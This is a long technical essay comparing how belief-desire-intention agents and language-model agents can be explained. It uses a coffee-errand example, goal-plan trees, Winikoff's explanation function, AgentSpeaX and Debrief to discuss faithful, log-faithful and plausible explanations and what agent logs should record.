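# What explaining BDI agents teaches about explaining language-model agents

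## BDI agents, language-model agents and their reasons

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions by matching stored beliefs and goals against a library of plans. Programmers have built such agents since the 1980s, for jobs including air traffic management and fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. A language-model agent is a newer kind of program that runs a language model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads observations, writes text and calls tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

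People ask both BDI agents and language-model agents why they did something. The question is easier to answer for BDI agents, because the beliefs and goals cited in their explanations are stored as data in the program's memory. Language-model agents also state beliefs and goals, often very fluently, but it is much less clear whether those statements describe what led to the action. How much the methods for explaining BDI agents help with language-model agents depends largely on this difference.

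### The coffee task

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues imagine an academic called Jo who needs coffee while visiting another university. There are three places to get it. A machine in the kitchen makes bad coffee for free, but only for people with a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes decent coffee, but Jo can use it only when Ann is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee.

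In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives a software agent the coffee errand. In this scenario, Ann is out, and the agent has money and its own staff card but could also borrow a colleague's. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

Below, a BDI agent and a language-model agent both do this errand. The BDI version is Winikoff's. The language-model version, including its log and quoted sentences, is invented for illustration.

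### How a BDI agent chooses an action

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed that idea into a formal logic and working software. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) sets out their design in full. In it, beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, which it updates after sensing something. A belief can be as simple as a variable or a row in a database. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, stress that beliefs represent the agent's own partial and possibly inaccurate view. If Ann slips back into her office unnoticed, the coffee agent goes on believing that she is out.

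Desires are the agent's objectives, and some may conflict with others. A goal, in most of this literature, is a desire that the agent is actively pursuing. A plan specifies what triggers it, what condition must hold before the agent can use it, and what actions and smaller goals it consists of. Programmers usually write the plans in advance. An intention is a plan that the agent has adopted but not yet finished.

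BDI agents store intentions so that they don't have to work out the best action afresh at every moment. Rao and Georgeff point out that the world can change while a program computes. Constant recalculation uses up the time for acting, but blindly executing an old choice risks carrying out a plan that no longer makes sense. A stored intention lets the agent keep to a choice until some stated condition releases it. In OASIS, their air traffic system for Sydney airport, one agent worked out a landing order and did not reconsider it just because the wind changed. It kept to the order until every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

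The interpreter, the part of the program that runs all this, repeats one cycle. Suppose the goal of getting coffee has just arrived in its queue of events. The interpreter finds the plans whose trigger matches that goal and tests each plan's condition against the stored beliefs. A staff card is available, so the kitchen plan stays. Ann is not in her office, so the office plan drops out. The agent has money, so the shop plan stays too. Next the interpreter deliberates, which means it applies whatever selection rule the programmer supplied. Winikoff's agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee, so the interpreter adds the kitchen plan to the agent's intentions.

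If the next step of an intention is an action, the interpreter executes it. The kitchen plan opens with a smaller goal, getting a staff card, so the interpreter must first match plans to that goal. Two plans fit, using the agent's own card and borrowing a colleague's. A second preference favours the agent's own card, so the agent takes it. The interpreter then collects any new events from outside, deletes the goals that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve, and starts the cycle again. In later cycles, the agent walks to the kitchen and gets the coffee.

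None of this strictly required separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff say that one can specify a system in those terms and build it another way. They chose separate data structures partly because these are useful when the system has to communicate with people. According to Rao (1996), the people who built BDI systems generally used data structures because proving theorems in the full logics was too complex.

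The choice made explanation much easier. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a BDI agent's log typically preserves its past beliefs and goals along with its actions. An algorithm can search that log for the beliefs and goals that bear on a given action. Winikoff's algorithm does this by working through a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's goals with its possible actions as the leaves.

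### What a language-model agent leaves behind

A language model takes a text prompt and produces a probability distribution over possible continuations, from which the software samples one. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defines a language model as a stochastic function from language to language. The same prompt can therefore lead to different actions. The definition also covers tool use, since the model requests a tool in text and receives the result as text.

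A typical set of instructions appears in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026), for an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia. The prompt offers the model three actions: search for an entry, look up a keyword in the entry, or finish with an answer. It tells the model to write a numbered thought and then one action. The surrounding program carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt as an observation, and calls the model again. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a complete run of such an agent as a sequence

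τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at a step, a the action it takes and o the observation that comes back. They argue that the thing to explain is now this whole sequence, since an agent can fail through a mistake that it made many steps earlier.

In a simple loop like this, the user's request, the facts from the tools and the model's own earlier sentences are all in one long text, and the model computes the next piece of text from it. No line of code looks up a belief or compares two goals.

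In the coffee version, the prompt contains a request for coffee and a description of the three sources. The agent has tools for checking Ann's office, checking its belongings, taking a card, walking somewhere and operating a machine. It checks the office and finds that Ann is out. It checks its belongings and finds a staff card and some money, with a note that a colleague's card is free to borrow. Then it writes, "Ann is out and the shop costs money, so I'll use my own card in the kitchen." It takes the card, walks to the kitchen and gets the coffee. That evening the user asks why it took its own card, and it answers that it did not want to bother a colleague.

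This run produces three things that are easy to confuse. The execution log is the record of inputs, observations, tool calls and results, here the request, the two checks and what they returned, the card, the walk and the coffee. The software around the model writes it, and raw logs usually also contain bookkeeping such as timestamps and call identifiers. The reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before it acts, here the sentence about Ann and the shop. The self-report is the model's answer when someone asks about its beliefs, goals or reasons, here the remark about not bothering a colleague.

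One file often holds both the log and the reasoning trace. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, use such files and separate evidence returned by the environment from evidence the agent supplied, such as its reflections and the inputs it wrote for its tools. This separation matters because a tool result of "Ann: out" shows what information reached the model, while the model's sentence "Ann is out" shows only that the model wrote it.

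The reasoning trace may have influenced the agent's action, because it comes before the action and is part of the text from which the model produces it. A self-report given after the action cannot have influenced it, though it may still be accurate. It comes from a fresh run of the model on a new prompt, even when the question is asked immediately after the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model about its surroundings in separate runs from those in which it acted. For that reason, they analysed the answers separately and left them out of their main measure of whether the model's actions fitted its beliefs.

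### The reasons people give

Beliefs and desires entered BDI research through philosophy, but researchers who study explanation also have a motive from psychology for keeping them. Bertram Malle and his collaborators have spent years collecting and sorting the explanations that people give of behaviour. They first distinguish behaviour that people see as intentional from behaviour that people see as unintentional. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate the distinction with two sentences. In the first, Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well. In the second, Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. Her wish is her reason for choosing to study, but it merely causes her nervousness, which she did not choose.

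According to Knobe and Malle, people most commonly explain intentional acts by citing reasons, which are beliefs, desires and valuings. Malle's (2000) manual for sorting explanations, *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes the three by whether they can be fulfilled or can be true or false. A desire can be fulfilled, as when Anne watered the plants because she wanted them to thrive. A belief can be true or false, as when she applied for the job because she thought she fit the requirements. A valuing is a liking or an attitude, which can be neither fulfilled nor true, as when Anne applauded the musicians because she liked how they played.

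Winikoff and colleagues built on this scheme because they expected people to follow an explanation more easily when it uses the concepts people use to explain one another's behaviour. They cite experiments in which people explained robots in the same terms. BDI agents already had beliefs and desires, but Winikoff and colleagues had to add valuings, and the concept changed slightly. Malle's examples are likings for a single thing, such as skiing, whereas a valuing in a BDI explanation is a preference for one option over another.

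The coffee task shows why an explanation can need preferences as well as goals and beliefs. In the original story, Jo cares most about the quality of the coffee. Ann is out and he has money, so he goes to the shop. Winikoff's agent has the same goal and the same relevant beliefs, but it goes to the kitchen. Only the preference differs, so goals and beliefs alone cannot explain why either of them went where they did.

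In Malle's account, people who cite a reason assume that the agent was aware of it when deciding and that it gave the agent sensible grounds for the act. Malle and colleagues call these the assumptions of subjectivity and rationality. Other explanations of intentional acts make neither assumption. For example, "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" gives background to Kim's decision without implying that she reasoned from her laziness. Malle and colleagues call this kind of explanation a causal history of reasons.

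A BDI agent meets a modest, mechanical version of both conditions. The interpreter consults the belief at the moment of choice, and a programmer wrote the plan to achieve the goal. The programmer's motive for ranking the kitchen above the shop belongs to the causal history, as does a language model's training. It might be true and useful to say that the coffee agent learned from text in which people avoid bothering their colleagues, but that would not be the agent's reason for taking its own card. The agent's fluent sentences don't establish whether it had a reason in Malle's sense, one that influenced its choice at the time.

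### Faithful, log-faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful when it names what produced the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. "I did not go to Ann's office because I believed she was out" is faithful for the BDI agent, because the interpreter checked that belief and dropped the office plan because of it. The explanation would be faithful even if Ann had been at her desk all along, since the program still used the belief.

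An explanation is plausible when people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Most people would accept "I went to the kitchen because there was a long queue at the shop", although the task contains no queue. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's real reasoning. Ratings from people measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such ratings cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

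So researchers have to assess faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the simplification fails.

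A third standard falls between these two and is much easier for an investigator to check. An explanation is log-faithful when the execution log supports every claim in it, whether or not it names the cause. "The agent checked Ann's office, found that she was out, and then went to the kitchen with its own card" is log-faithful for the language-model agent because the log has an entry for each part. The explanation has to avoid the word "because", since a log records the order of events but not whether one made any difference to the next.

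The standard comes from Vineis and colleagues, who require a pointer into the record for every positive claim about what the agent knew or treated as settled. They acknowledge that their method can explain only what someone logged. Many explanations do not meet this standard. When they gave a model the raw record and simply asked for an explanation, human raters found 73% of the 26 resulting narratives reasonably complete but rejected 46% of them outright as unfaithful to the record.

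An explanation can also be faithful without being log-faithful. Suppose the language-model agent chose the kitchen because it came first in the prompt's list, and would have chosen the shop had the shop come first. The log contains the list but doesn't show that its order mattered. Someone would have to shuffle the list and rerun the agent to find out. The user might well find the true explanation less convincing than the one about the queue.

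### Reasons as inputs and reasons as outputs

When the BDI agent's explanation cites the belief that Ann is out, that belief is an entry the interpreter read when selecting the action. If the entry were changed, the interpreter would have three plans to choose from instead of two, and anyone with the program and its stored data could work out what it would do. The explanation could still be wrong, because the code that assembles it may have bugs, and Jacovi and Goldberg are right that a claim to be interpretable by design needs checking like any other. But the checking is ordinary debugging, because every step of the program can be inspected.

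The beliefs and goals that a language-model agent states are outputs, and their influence on its action has to be tested. When the agent writes "Ann is out and the shop costs money", those words may have led it to choose the kitchen, or it may have been going there whatever it wrote. Both happen. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent made to start from a denial of human-caused climate change still gave practically its original answer, while Okcu and colleagues could strongly redirect a model's choice of action by altering its reasoning text.

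## How a BDI agent's explanation is computed

Software explains a BDI agent's action by retracing the choice that led to it. It needs a log of what happened and a description of the agent's options at each point, which researchers usually write as a goal-plan tree.

### The goal-plan tree

Each action, or leaf, in a goal-plan tree can have a precondition, which must be true before the agent performs it, and a postcondition, which the action makes true. Each goal has one or more children, which may be actions or smaller goals, and a type that determines how the agent deals with them. Winikoff distinguishes five types:

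- *all*: the agent does every child, in any order.
- *seq*: the agent does every child, in the order given.
- *one*: the agent picks one child whose condition holds.
- *sone*: the agent goes through the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds.
- *xone*: the agent picks one child, and the designer has marked the conditions as mutually exclusive, so there is never more than one child to pick from.

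The coffee task has this tree:

```
get coffee (one)
   if a staff card is available: get kitchen coffee (seq)
      get a staff card (one)
         if the agent has its own card: take own card
         if a colleague's card is available: borrow a card
      go to the kitchen
      use the kitchen machine
   if Ann is in her office: get office coffee (seq)
      go to the office
      take a pod
      use Ann's machine
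   if the agent has money: get shop coffee (seq)
      go to the shop
      pay
      collect the coffee
```

The preconditions for the last kitchen step, using the machine, are that the agent is holding a card and is in the kitchen. Taking or borrowing a card satisfies the first, and walking to the kitchen satisfies the second.

### The explanation function

The explanation function takes an action X and a log T and returns a set of explanatory factors, each of which is a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V). In the definition below, the path to X consists of X and all the goals above it. Where the agent had to choose between children, N is the child on the path and M is any of the others.

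```
E(X, T) =
   { D: G        where G is a goal above X, of type all or seq }
 ∪ { B: c        where c is a precondition of X or of an action
                 before X in T, and no earlier step was sure
                 to make c true }
 ∪ { B: cond(N)  where N is on the path to X }
 ∪ { B: ¬cond(M) where the choice was of type one and
                 cond(M) was false }
 ∪ { V: M < N    where the choice was of type one and
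                 cond(M) was true }
```

The first line supplies the agent's goals, except those where the agent made a choice, because the option it chose is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". Harbers, Broekens and colleagues noticed the same problem when they built explainable characters for training simulations. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, their example of a useless explanation is that a character cycles to the shop because it wants to go to the shop.

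The second and third lines cover what made the action possible. Preconditions of earlier actions count too, since the agent could not have reached X without them. But the function removes any precondition that the agent's own earlier steps were certain to bring about. For example, "because I was in the kitchen" would be an odd answer to why the agent used the kitchen machine, when walking there was part of the same plan.

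The fourth and fifth lines explain the choice. For each option the agent did not take, the function checks whether the option was open, meaning that its condition held. If so, it returns a valuing, which is a preference for the option the agent took. Otherwise, it returns the failed condition. The *sone* and *xone* types need fewer factors. For *sone*, the function returns only the failed conditions of options earlier in the order, because the agent never reached the later ones. For *xone*, it returns no failed conditions, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the others were false. Neither type produces a valuing, since the agent never had two open options to compare.

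### Six factors for taking a card

In Winikoff's version of the errand, every option is open except Ann's office, and someone asks why the agent took its own card.

Three goals are above that action. The function drops "get a staff card" and "get coffee" because the agent made a choice at each, and it keeps "get kitchen coffee". The action's precondition is that the agent has its own card. The branch leading to the action has the same condition, but a set keeps only one copy. Higher up, the kitchen branch has the condition that a staff card is available.

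That leaves the two choices. Borrowing a card was open, so the function returns a preference for the agent's own card. Of the other two sources of coffee, the office was closed and the shop was open, which gives one failed condition and one more preference. The full answer has six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | The only *seq* goal above the action |
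| Belief: the agent has its own card | The action's precondition and the condition on its branch |
| Belief: a staff card is available | The condition on the kitchen branch |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | The failed condition on the office branch |
| Valuing: own card over a colleague's card | An open option at "get a staff card" |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | An open option at "get coffee" |

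Asking about a later action gives a different set of factors. If the question is why the agent used the kitchen machine, the explanation has five factors. It excludes the preference between cards, because the choice of card is no longer on the path. It still includes the belief that the agent has its own card, because that is a precondition of an earlier action. It also excludes the precondition for using the machine, because the agent's earlier steps made both parts of it true.

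None of the six factors covers what the card was for, although many people would answer the question with "to use the coffee machine". The earlier function in *Why Bad Coffee?* could produce that answer because Winikoff and colleagues included a factor for actions that prepare for later ones. This factor applies when one action's postcondition is a necessary part of another's precondition. The function also had a factor for failed attempts. Suppose Jo sets off for Ann's office, finds that she has just left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead. If asked why, he can answer that he has money, prefers good coffee to bad, and has already tried and failed to get pod coffee.

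### Explaining one execution of a plan

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent could do in general, which is enough for an errand that happens once, but many agents repeat the same task. In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues give the example of a robot that checks a series of locations for garbage. It has two plans for the goal of checking locations. If there is no garbage at its current location, the robot moves to the next one and adopts the goal of checking again. If there is garbage, the robot picks it up and carries it to a disposal point.

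Even this small program causes two problems for an explanation based on the tree. One plan for checking locations contains the goal of checking locations, so the tree contains endlessly nested copies of itself. The robot also moves to the next location many times, so "why did you move to the next location?" could refer to any of those moves.

A further problem is that a condition can be false at one moment and true at the next. Suppose the robot finds no garbage at time 1 and moves on, then finds garbage at time 2 and picks it up. Both facts belong to the history of the pick-up, because the robot reached the garbage by moving on from a clean location. Without times attached to the factors, the explanation contains both "there was no garbage" and "there was garbage", which looks like a contradiction. Winikoff's definition attaches a time to each factor, but he then leaves the times out, and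 his function looks up only one truth value for each condition.

AgentSpeaX avoids these problems by working from plan instances. A plan instance is one use of a plan, with its details filled in and the time the agent selected it. For each time, the log stores the agent's beliefs, its plan instances and the step it carried out. A step can be an action, a change to a belief, a test of a belief or the adoption of a smaller goal. The user asks why the agent did X at time *t*, and each factor in the answer has its own time.

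The rules otherwise follow the tree version closely. If X occurred anywhere inside a plan instance, the factors include the goal of that instance and the belief that satisfied the plan's condition when the agent selected the plan. The failed conditions and the preferences come from other plans for the same goal.

The robot's explanation for picking up garbage at time 2 includes five goals. One is the goal behind the checking plan it selected at time 1, and the other four belong to time 2. The explanation also includes the beliefs that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2. The last factor is that the condition "no garbage" failed at time 2, which ruled out the plan for moving on.

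The times remove the contradiction, but the answer is repetitive because it reports both that there was garbage at time 2 and that "no garbage" failed at time 2, which are the same fact. A designer could remove the second version by marking this choice as *xone* in a goal-plan tree. Answers can also become very long because each new round of checking is nested inside the previous one. If the robot passed a hundred clean locations before finding garbage, these rules would return a hundred separate beliefs that there was no garbage.

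### The residual of a precondition

AgentSpeaX also leaves out the parts of a precondition that the agent's earlier steps established. Winikoff and colleagues call what remains the residual. If C is the precondition and S is the set of facts that earlier steps established, the residual is a condition C′ such that S and C′ together imply C. The explanation cites C′ instead of C.

The kitchen machine, for example, requires the agent to hold a card and be in the kitchen. If the agent walked there as part of its plan but already held a card when it started, S contains only "in the kitchen", and the residual is "holds a card". If the plan included both getting a card and walking to the kitchen, there is no residual, and the explanation omits the precondition.

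The published procedure can go wrong when a precondition consists of alternatives joined by "or". It deletes the established facts from each alternative and joins what is left. Suppose the machine accepted either a card or a coin, and the agent had picked up a card earlier. The procedure deletes "holds a card", which leaves nothing of that alternative, so it discards it and returns the other one, "holds a coin". The explanation then cites a coin that the agent may never have had.

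The agent did not believe this result, even though it satisfies the formal definition because a card and a coin together imply "a card or a coin". To fix this, the procedure should return nothing if earlier steps fully establish any one of the alternatives.

### What makes these explanations faithful

People sometimes call these explanations faithful by construction because the interpreter reads the beliefs they cite. This is true only if the agent and its records meet four conditions.

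The log must preserve what the agent believed at the time as well as what it did. The explainer also needs the agent's plans, because a list of actions doesn't show the options the agent passed over. In *The Secret Life of Traces*, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues built a logger for Jason, a widely used interpreter for BDI programs. For one cycle of the cleaning robot, the log lists the robot's beliefs and plans, then its new position and the garbage it perceived, and then the event it chose to deal with.

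Even a log this detailed can have gaps. The cleaning robot does not store the belief that it is at the disposal point. It infers its location when needed, using a rule that it is at a known place if its coordinates match that place's. When the robot arrives, the log records its new coordinates but not the new belief. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari identify this as a limit of their method, which searches the log for the last event that eliminated an alternative. If a rule eliminated it, the log may contain no such event. AgentSpeaX can handle simple rules whose premises are all stored, but not rules that refer to themselves or depend on something being absent.

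The log also has to connect each action to the plan instance that produced it. AgentSpeaX does this by assuming that each action appears in only one plan instance. If an action appears in more than one, the programmer has to give it a different name in each.

**The interpreter must act only on what the log records.** This condition fails when part of the decision is made elsewhere. In another prototype by Ancona and colleagues, a BDI agent navigates an office by querying a separate neural network for the next area to enter. The agent's beliefs determine which areas are adjacent, and so which moves are allowed. The network then selects one of these moves, normally the one with the highest estimated future reward.

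A reader could tell from a log of the agent's beliefs why it could enter a particular area, but not why it picked that area over the others. Ancona and colleagues designed the system so that the network also returns its estimates. With these, an explainer could report that one move scored higher than another, but not why. During training, the scores don't account for every move, because the network sometimes picks one at random.

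The log must record the agent's preferences, because the six-factor function only infers them from the agent's choices. If two options were open and the agent took one, the function reports that the agent preferred it. This works for an agent that ranks its options, but for one that picks at random, the function would still return "I preferred my own card", which would be false.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff and colleagues label each source of coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and store how much each of these matters. The software can then give the reasons for a preference, for instance that the agent accepted worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

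Jason normally takes the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. That order might express a preference, or the programmer might have given it no thought. AgentSpeaX therefore includes a preference in a Jason agent's explanation only if extra information supports it. Davies and Esfandiari likewise conclude that, without a record of why the agent selected a plan, their method can explain why an alternative was blocked, but not always why the agent favoured one usable plan over another.

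**The explainer must know the preconditions.** The language that Jason runs has conditions on plans but no standard place to state what an individual action requires. AgentSpeaX uses preconditions only where someone has supplied them. Omitting them makes the answer less detailed but adds nothing false.

But the missing detail can be what the user wanted. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) tested their explanation tool on a household robot that fetches beer. They deliberately removed the step in which the robot opens the fridge. The tool correctly reported that the robot gave up its goal because the action of getting the beer had failed. It could not report that the fridge was shut, because it had information only about the robot.

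It is still somewhat unclear how far AgentSpeaX meets these conditions in practice. Its explainer works, and its logger collects the data the explainer needs, but Winikoff and colleagues converted the cleaning robot's log into the explainer's format by hand. They say they can automate this step but had not yet done so.

### Beliefs that made no difference

An agent can meet all four conditions and still give a reason that didn't affect what it did. The coffee agent's fourth factor, for example, is that Ann is not in her office. The interpreter checked this, and Ann's absence ruled out office coffee. But whether her absence affected the agent's choice to take its card depends on how much the agent likes office coffee.

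If the agent prefers office coffee to kitchen coffee, as Jo does, then it needed a card because Ann was out. Had she been in, it would have gone to her office. If it prefers kitchen coffee to everything else, it would have taken its card even if Ann had been in. The six factors don't include how the agent ranks office coffee, and the function would return the same six in either case. Ann's absence is a good answer to "why didn't you go to Ann's office?", but it may be a poor one to "why did you take your own card?"

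Someone could settle this by changing the belief about Ann and running the selection rule again, but the explanation function doesn't include that step.

The problem does not arise when the agent tries its options in a fixed order. If an earlier option had been available, the agent would have taken it, so every failed condition the function returns affected the agent's choice. Jason works this way by default, so AgentSpeaX's answers about Jason agents are better in this respect than the six-factor answer about coffee.

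Designers can also add idle beliefs on purpose. Harbers and colleagues suggest giving plans extra conditions that are always true, because these can put useful background into an explanation without affecting what the agent does. For example, a designer could add "the kitchen machine is free" as a condition on the kitchen plan. Each time, the interpreter would check the condition and the explanation would include it, though it would never rule anything out. It might well help a user who doesn't know what the machine costs.

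### Same behaviour, different explanations

The structure of the tree affects explanations too, even when it doesn't affect behaviour. Harbers and colleagues show this with an action that a designer could place at either of two levels in a hierarchy. If the agent does everything in sequence, it performs the same actions in the same order either way. But the goal directly above the action changes, so an explanation that cites this goal also changes.

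A designer could change the coffee tree in the same way. In the original, getting a card, walking to the kitchen and using the machine are three steps of one goal. The designer could group the first two under a new goal, "prepare to use the machine". The agent would behave exactly as before, but if asked why it walked to the kitchen, it would give two goals instead of one.

In another example from Harbers and colleagues, a character must report to a head officer. The designer might treat going to the officer and passing on the news as two consecutive steps, where going to the officer makes it possible to report. Or the designer might treat going to the officer as a subgoal of reporting, which makes it part of how the character reports.

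Each explanation can be faithful to its own program. But someone who can only watch the agent can't tell which is right, because the two programs do the same thing. Harbers and colleagues therefore advise designing the hierarchy with explanation in mind, using goals and beliefs that will mean something to the people who read them.

### Why the designer wrote the plan

An explanation built from a tree or a log cannot go further back than the agent's program. It can show that the coffee agent ranked its own card above a colleague's, but not why someone gave the agent that ranking.

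In an example from Yan and colleagues, the household robot refuses to bring its owner more beer and sends a message saying that the Department of Health does not allow more than ten beers a day. When asked why the robot sent this message, their tool cites an intention connected with the goal of getting the owner a beer. The surrounding log shows that none of the usual plans for that goal was available, so the robot used a plan for handling failure, which sent the message. The robot has no belief about the Department of Health, because its programmer wrote those words into the plan.

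Yan and colleagues want explanations at three levels. Explanations for programmers refer to the details of Jason, and those for designers refer to beliefs, desires and intentions. Explanations for users would refer to what the system is supposed to do, such as follow a rule about ten beers. They have built the first two levels. For the third, developers would have to write down the system's requirements and link them to events in the log, because the program does not contain the requirements.

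## Recording what a language-model agent did and what it had seen

The software around a language-model agent has no store of beliefs or plans to copy into a log, so an explainer has to infer from what the log does record what the agent took to be true.

### Debrief

Earlier explanation systems have also had incomplete access to the agent they explained. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that answered questions about the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot ran on Soar, an architecture in which if-then rules read and change a working memory. Harbers and colleagues later wrote that Debrief inferred the pilot's beliefs without having access to them.

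Johnson describes how Debrief recorded the pilot's working memory. Whenever the pilot made a decision that the developer had marked as explainable, Debrief stored every value that had changed since the previous such decision. It had no access to the rules, because Soar deliberately prevents a program from inspecting its own rules.

So Debrief found the pilot's reasons by experiment. Suppose a user asked why the pilot had started using its weapons. Debrief recalled the working memory from that moment, disconnected the pilot from its sensors and controls, and ran the decision again. Then it deleted items from memory one at a time. If the pilot chose a different action, the deleted item had mattered. In this case, Debrief needed seven reruns to find the relevant facts about the other aircraft, such as that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack.

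Debrief sometimes had to reconstruct one of the pilot's beliefs. It saved the working memory just after the pilot made a choice, when the choice might already have changed that memory. It then looked for a state between the saved one and the one before it in which the pilot would have made the same choice. Debrief could also miss a reason that was the absence of something, unless the developer had stored the absence as an explicit "unknown".

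Johnson tested the system with US Naval Reserve fighter pilots, who found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot. They often wanted to know why it held the beliefs cited in its explanations, so Johnson added a type of question that asks about beliefs.

The record of a language-model agent can be better than Debrief's in one respect, because the software can save the exact text the model received and nobody has to reconstruct it. But Debrief's record consisted of separate items, and the pilot's rules treated each one as a fact. A prompt may contain outdated or contradictory lines, and nothing marks which ones the model accepted. Harbers and colleagues' description fits the explainer of a language-model agent well, though it doesn't really fit Debrief.

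### What to log

*Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) proposes that agents with explicit goals log every decision in the same form. Each record contains what triggered the decision, what information the agent looked up, how it processed that information, what it did, and what changed. The decision must depend only on the trigger and the information looked up, so that anyone can repeat it from the log and check that it leads to the same action.

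The same form suits a language-model agent fairly well. The trigger is the latest message or tool result, the information is the whole prompt, the processing is a call to the model, and the action is usually a tool call. Repeating the decision is less reliable, because the software samples the model's output and the provider may replace the model. The log should therefore include the model version and sampling settings, though a rerun may still give a different action.

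The table below compares the fields with the events that Yan and colleagues log for agents written in Jason and with the other data that explainers of BDI agents use.

| Log for a language-model agent | BDI counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results and other observations | New percept | Close |
| Messages from people and other agents | New message, with its sender | Close |
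| Tool calls with their full inputs | External action triggered | Close |
| The success or error of each call | External action finished or failed | Close |
| The user's request and standing instructions | Goal created | Partial: the agent may pursue something else |
| Model version and sampling settings | The agent's program and interpreter | Partial: they identify the model but don't show how it chooses |
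| The full text sent to the model at each step | Belief base | Poor: the text was available, but the model may not have relied on it |
| The tools on offer | Plan options, with their conditions | Poor: the list doesn't show which courses of action the model considered |
| Any plan or to-do list that the agent writes | Intention created, suspended or removed | Poor: the model can ignore its own list |
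| The reasoning trace | Recorded preference | Poor: a preference may appear in the text without affecting the choice |

The fields with poor matches are still worth logging because later tests need them, but they can't serve the same purpose as their BDI counterparts. An example from Yan and colleagues shows why. Their household robot orders beer from a supermarket when the fridge is empty. Yan and colleagues deliberately removed the line of code that updates the robot's belief after a delivery. After the supermarket delivered the beer, the robot ordered five more.

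The robot's log lists the selected plan and its condition, which is that no beer is available in the fridge. A developer can tell from this entry which belief is out of date. If a language-model agent made the same mistake, its log would contain the delivery message and then a second order. A developer could not tell from those two entries whether the model had overlooked the message or decided that five beers were not enough.

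### One log, three accounts

Yan and colleagues' separate accounts for programmers, designers and users also depend on fixed event types. The programmers' account comes straight from the log. Software then applies rules that turn patterns of these events into more general events for designers. For example, when the agent selects a plan and creates an intention, the designers' account reports a new intention. When a new percept is followed by an added belief, it reports a new belief and its source. It leaves out operations inside the program, such as joining two pieces of text. The programmers' account of the robot refusing to bring more beer has twelve entries, and the designers' account has four.

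Other rules link each event to its explanation. Jason gives every intention a number, so the software can explain an event in the programmer's account by finding the latest earlier goal with the same number. In the designers' account, an intention explains an action, and a goal explains the intention.

Yan and colleagues have not built the account for users, but they sketch rules for producing it, which somebody would write for each application. One rule would translate the robot's dropped goal and its switch to a failure plan into a statement that a request was refused because of the daily limit. They have not tested the tool with users either, and it can't answer questions about why an agent did *not* do something.

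In a 2026 summary of this work, Yan and colleagues say the framework can also be mapped to language-model agents. They suggest adding a level that describes these agents using cognitive concepts, but they don't show how to build it.

Part of the mapping would still work. Tool calls, errors and messages have fixed types, so ordinary rules could turn them into accounts of what happened. But no events would match the rules for beliefs and intentions, and no intention number would connect an action to a goal. Software could tell users that someone asked for a beer and that the robot refused, but finding the reason for the refusal in the text would take interpretation.

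### Requirements and evidence

Vineis and colleagues use a language model for this interpretation, but they limit what it can add to the explanation. Their software first converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and sorts the material into six types: the user's query, tool inputs, tool outputs, the agent's reflections, errors and the final response.

The software then divides the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. Suppose the user asks which of two film directors was born first and wants a one-word answer. The requirements might be to find each director's date of birth, compare the dates and answer in one word.

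At each step, a language model proposes three marks for each requirement. One is for whether the agent treats the requirement as settled. If *a*ₜ₊₁ is the agent's next action and *r* is the requirement, this mark is

βₜ(*r*) = *f*(*a*ₜ₊₁, *r*),

which means that it depends on what the agent does next. The other two marks are for evidence, one covering the agent's own reflections and tool inputs and the other covering what the environment returns.

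Each positive mark needs a pointer into the log. A claim that the agent treats something as settled must point to its next action or to the original goal. A claim about evidence must point to an observation from the right source. Ordinary code checks the pointers and discards any proposal that fails, leaving the requirement open. An optional further check tests whether the cited text actually implies the requirement. Without that check, a pointer could lead to a real entry that doesn't support the claim.

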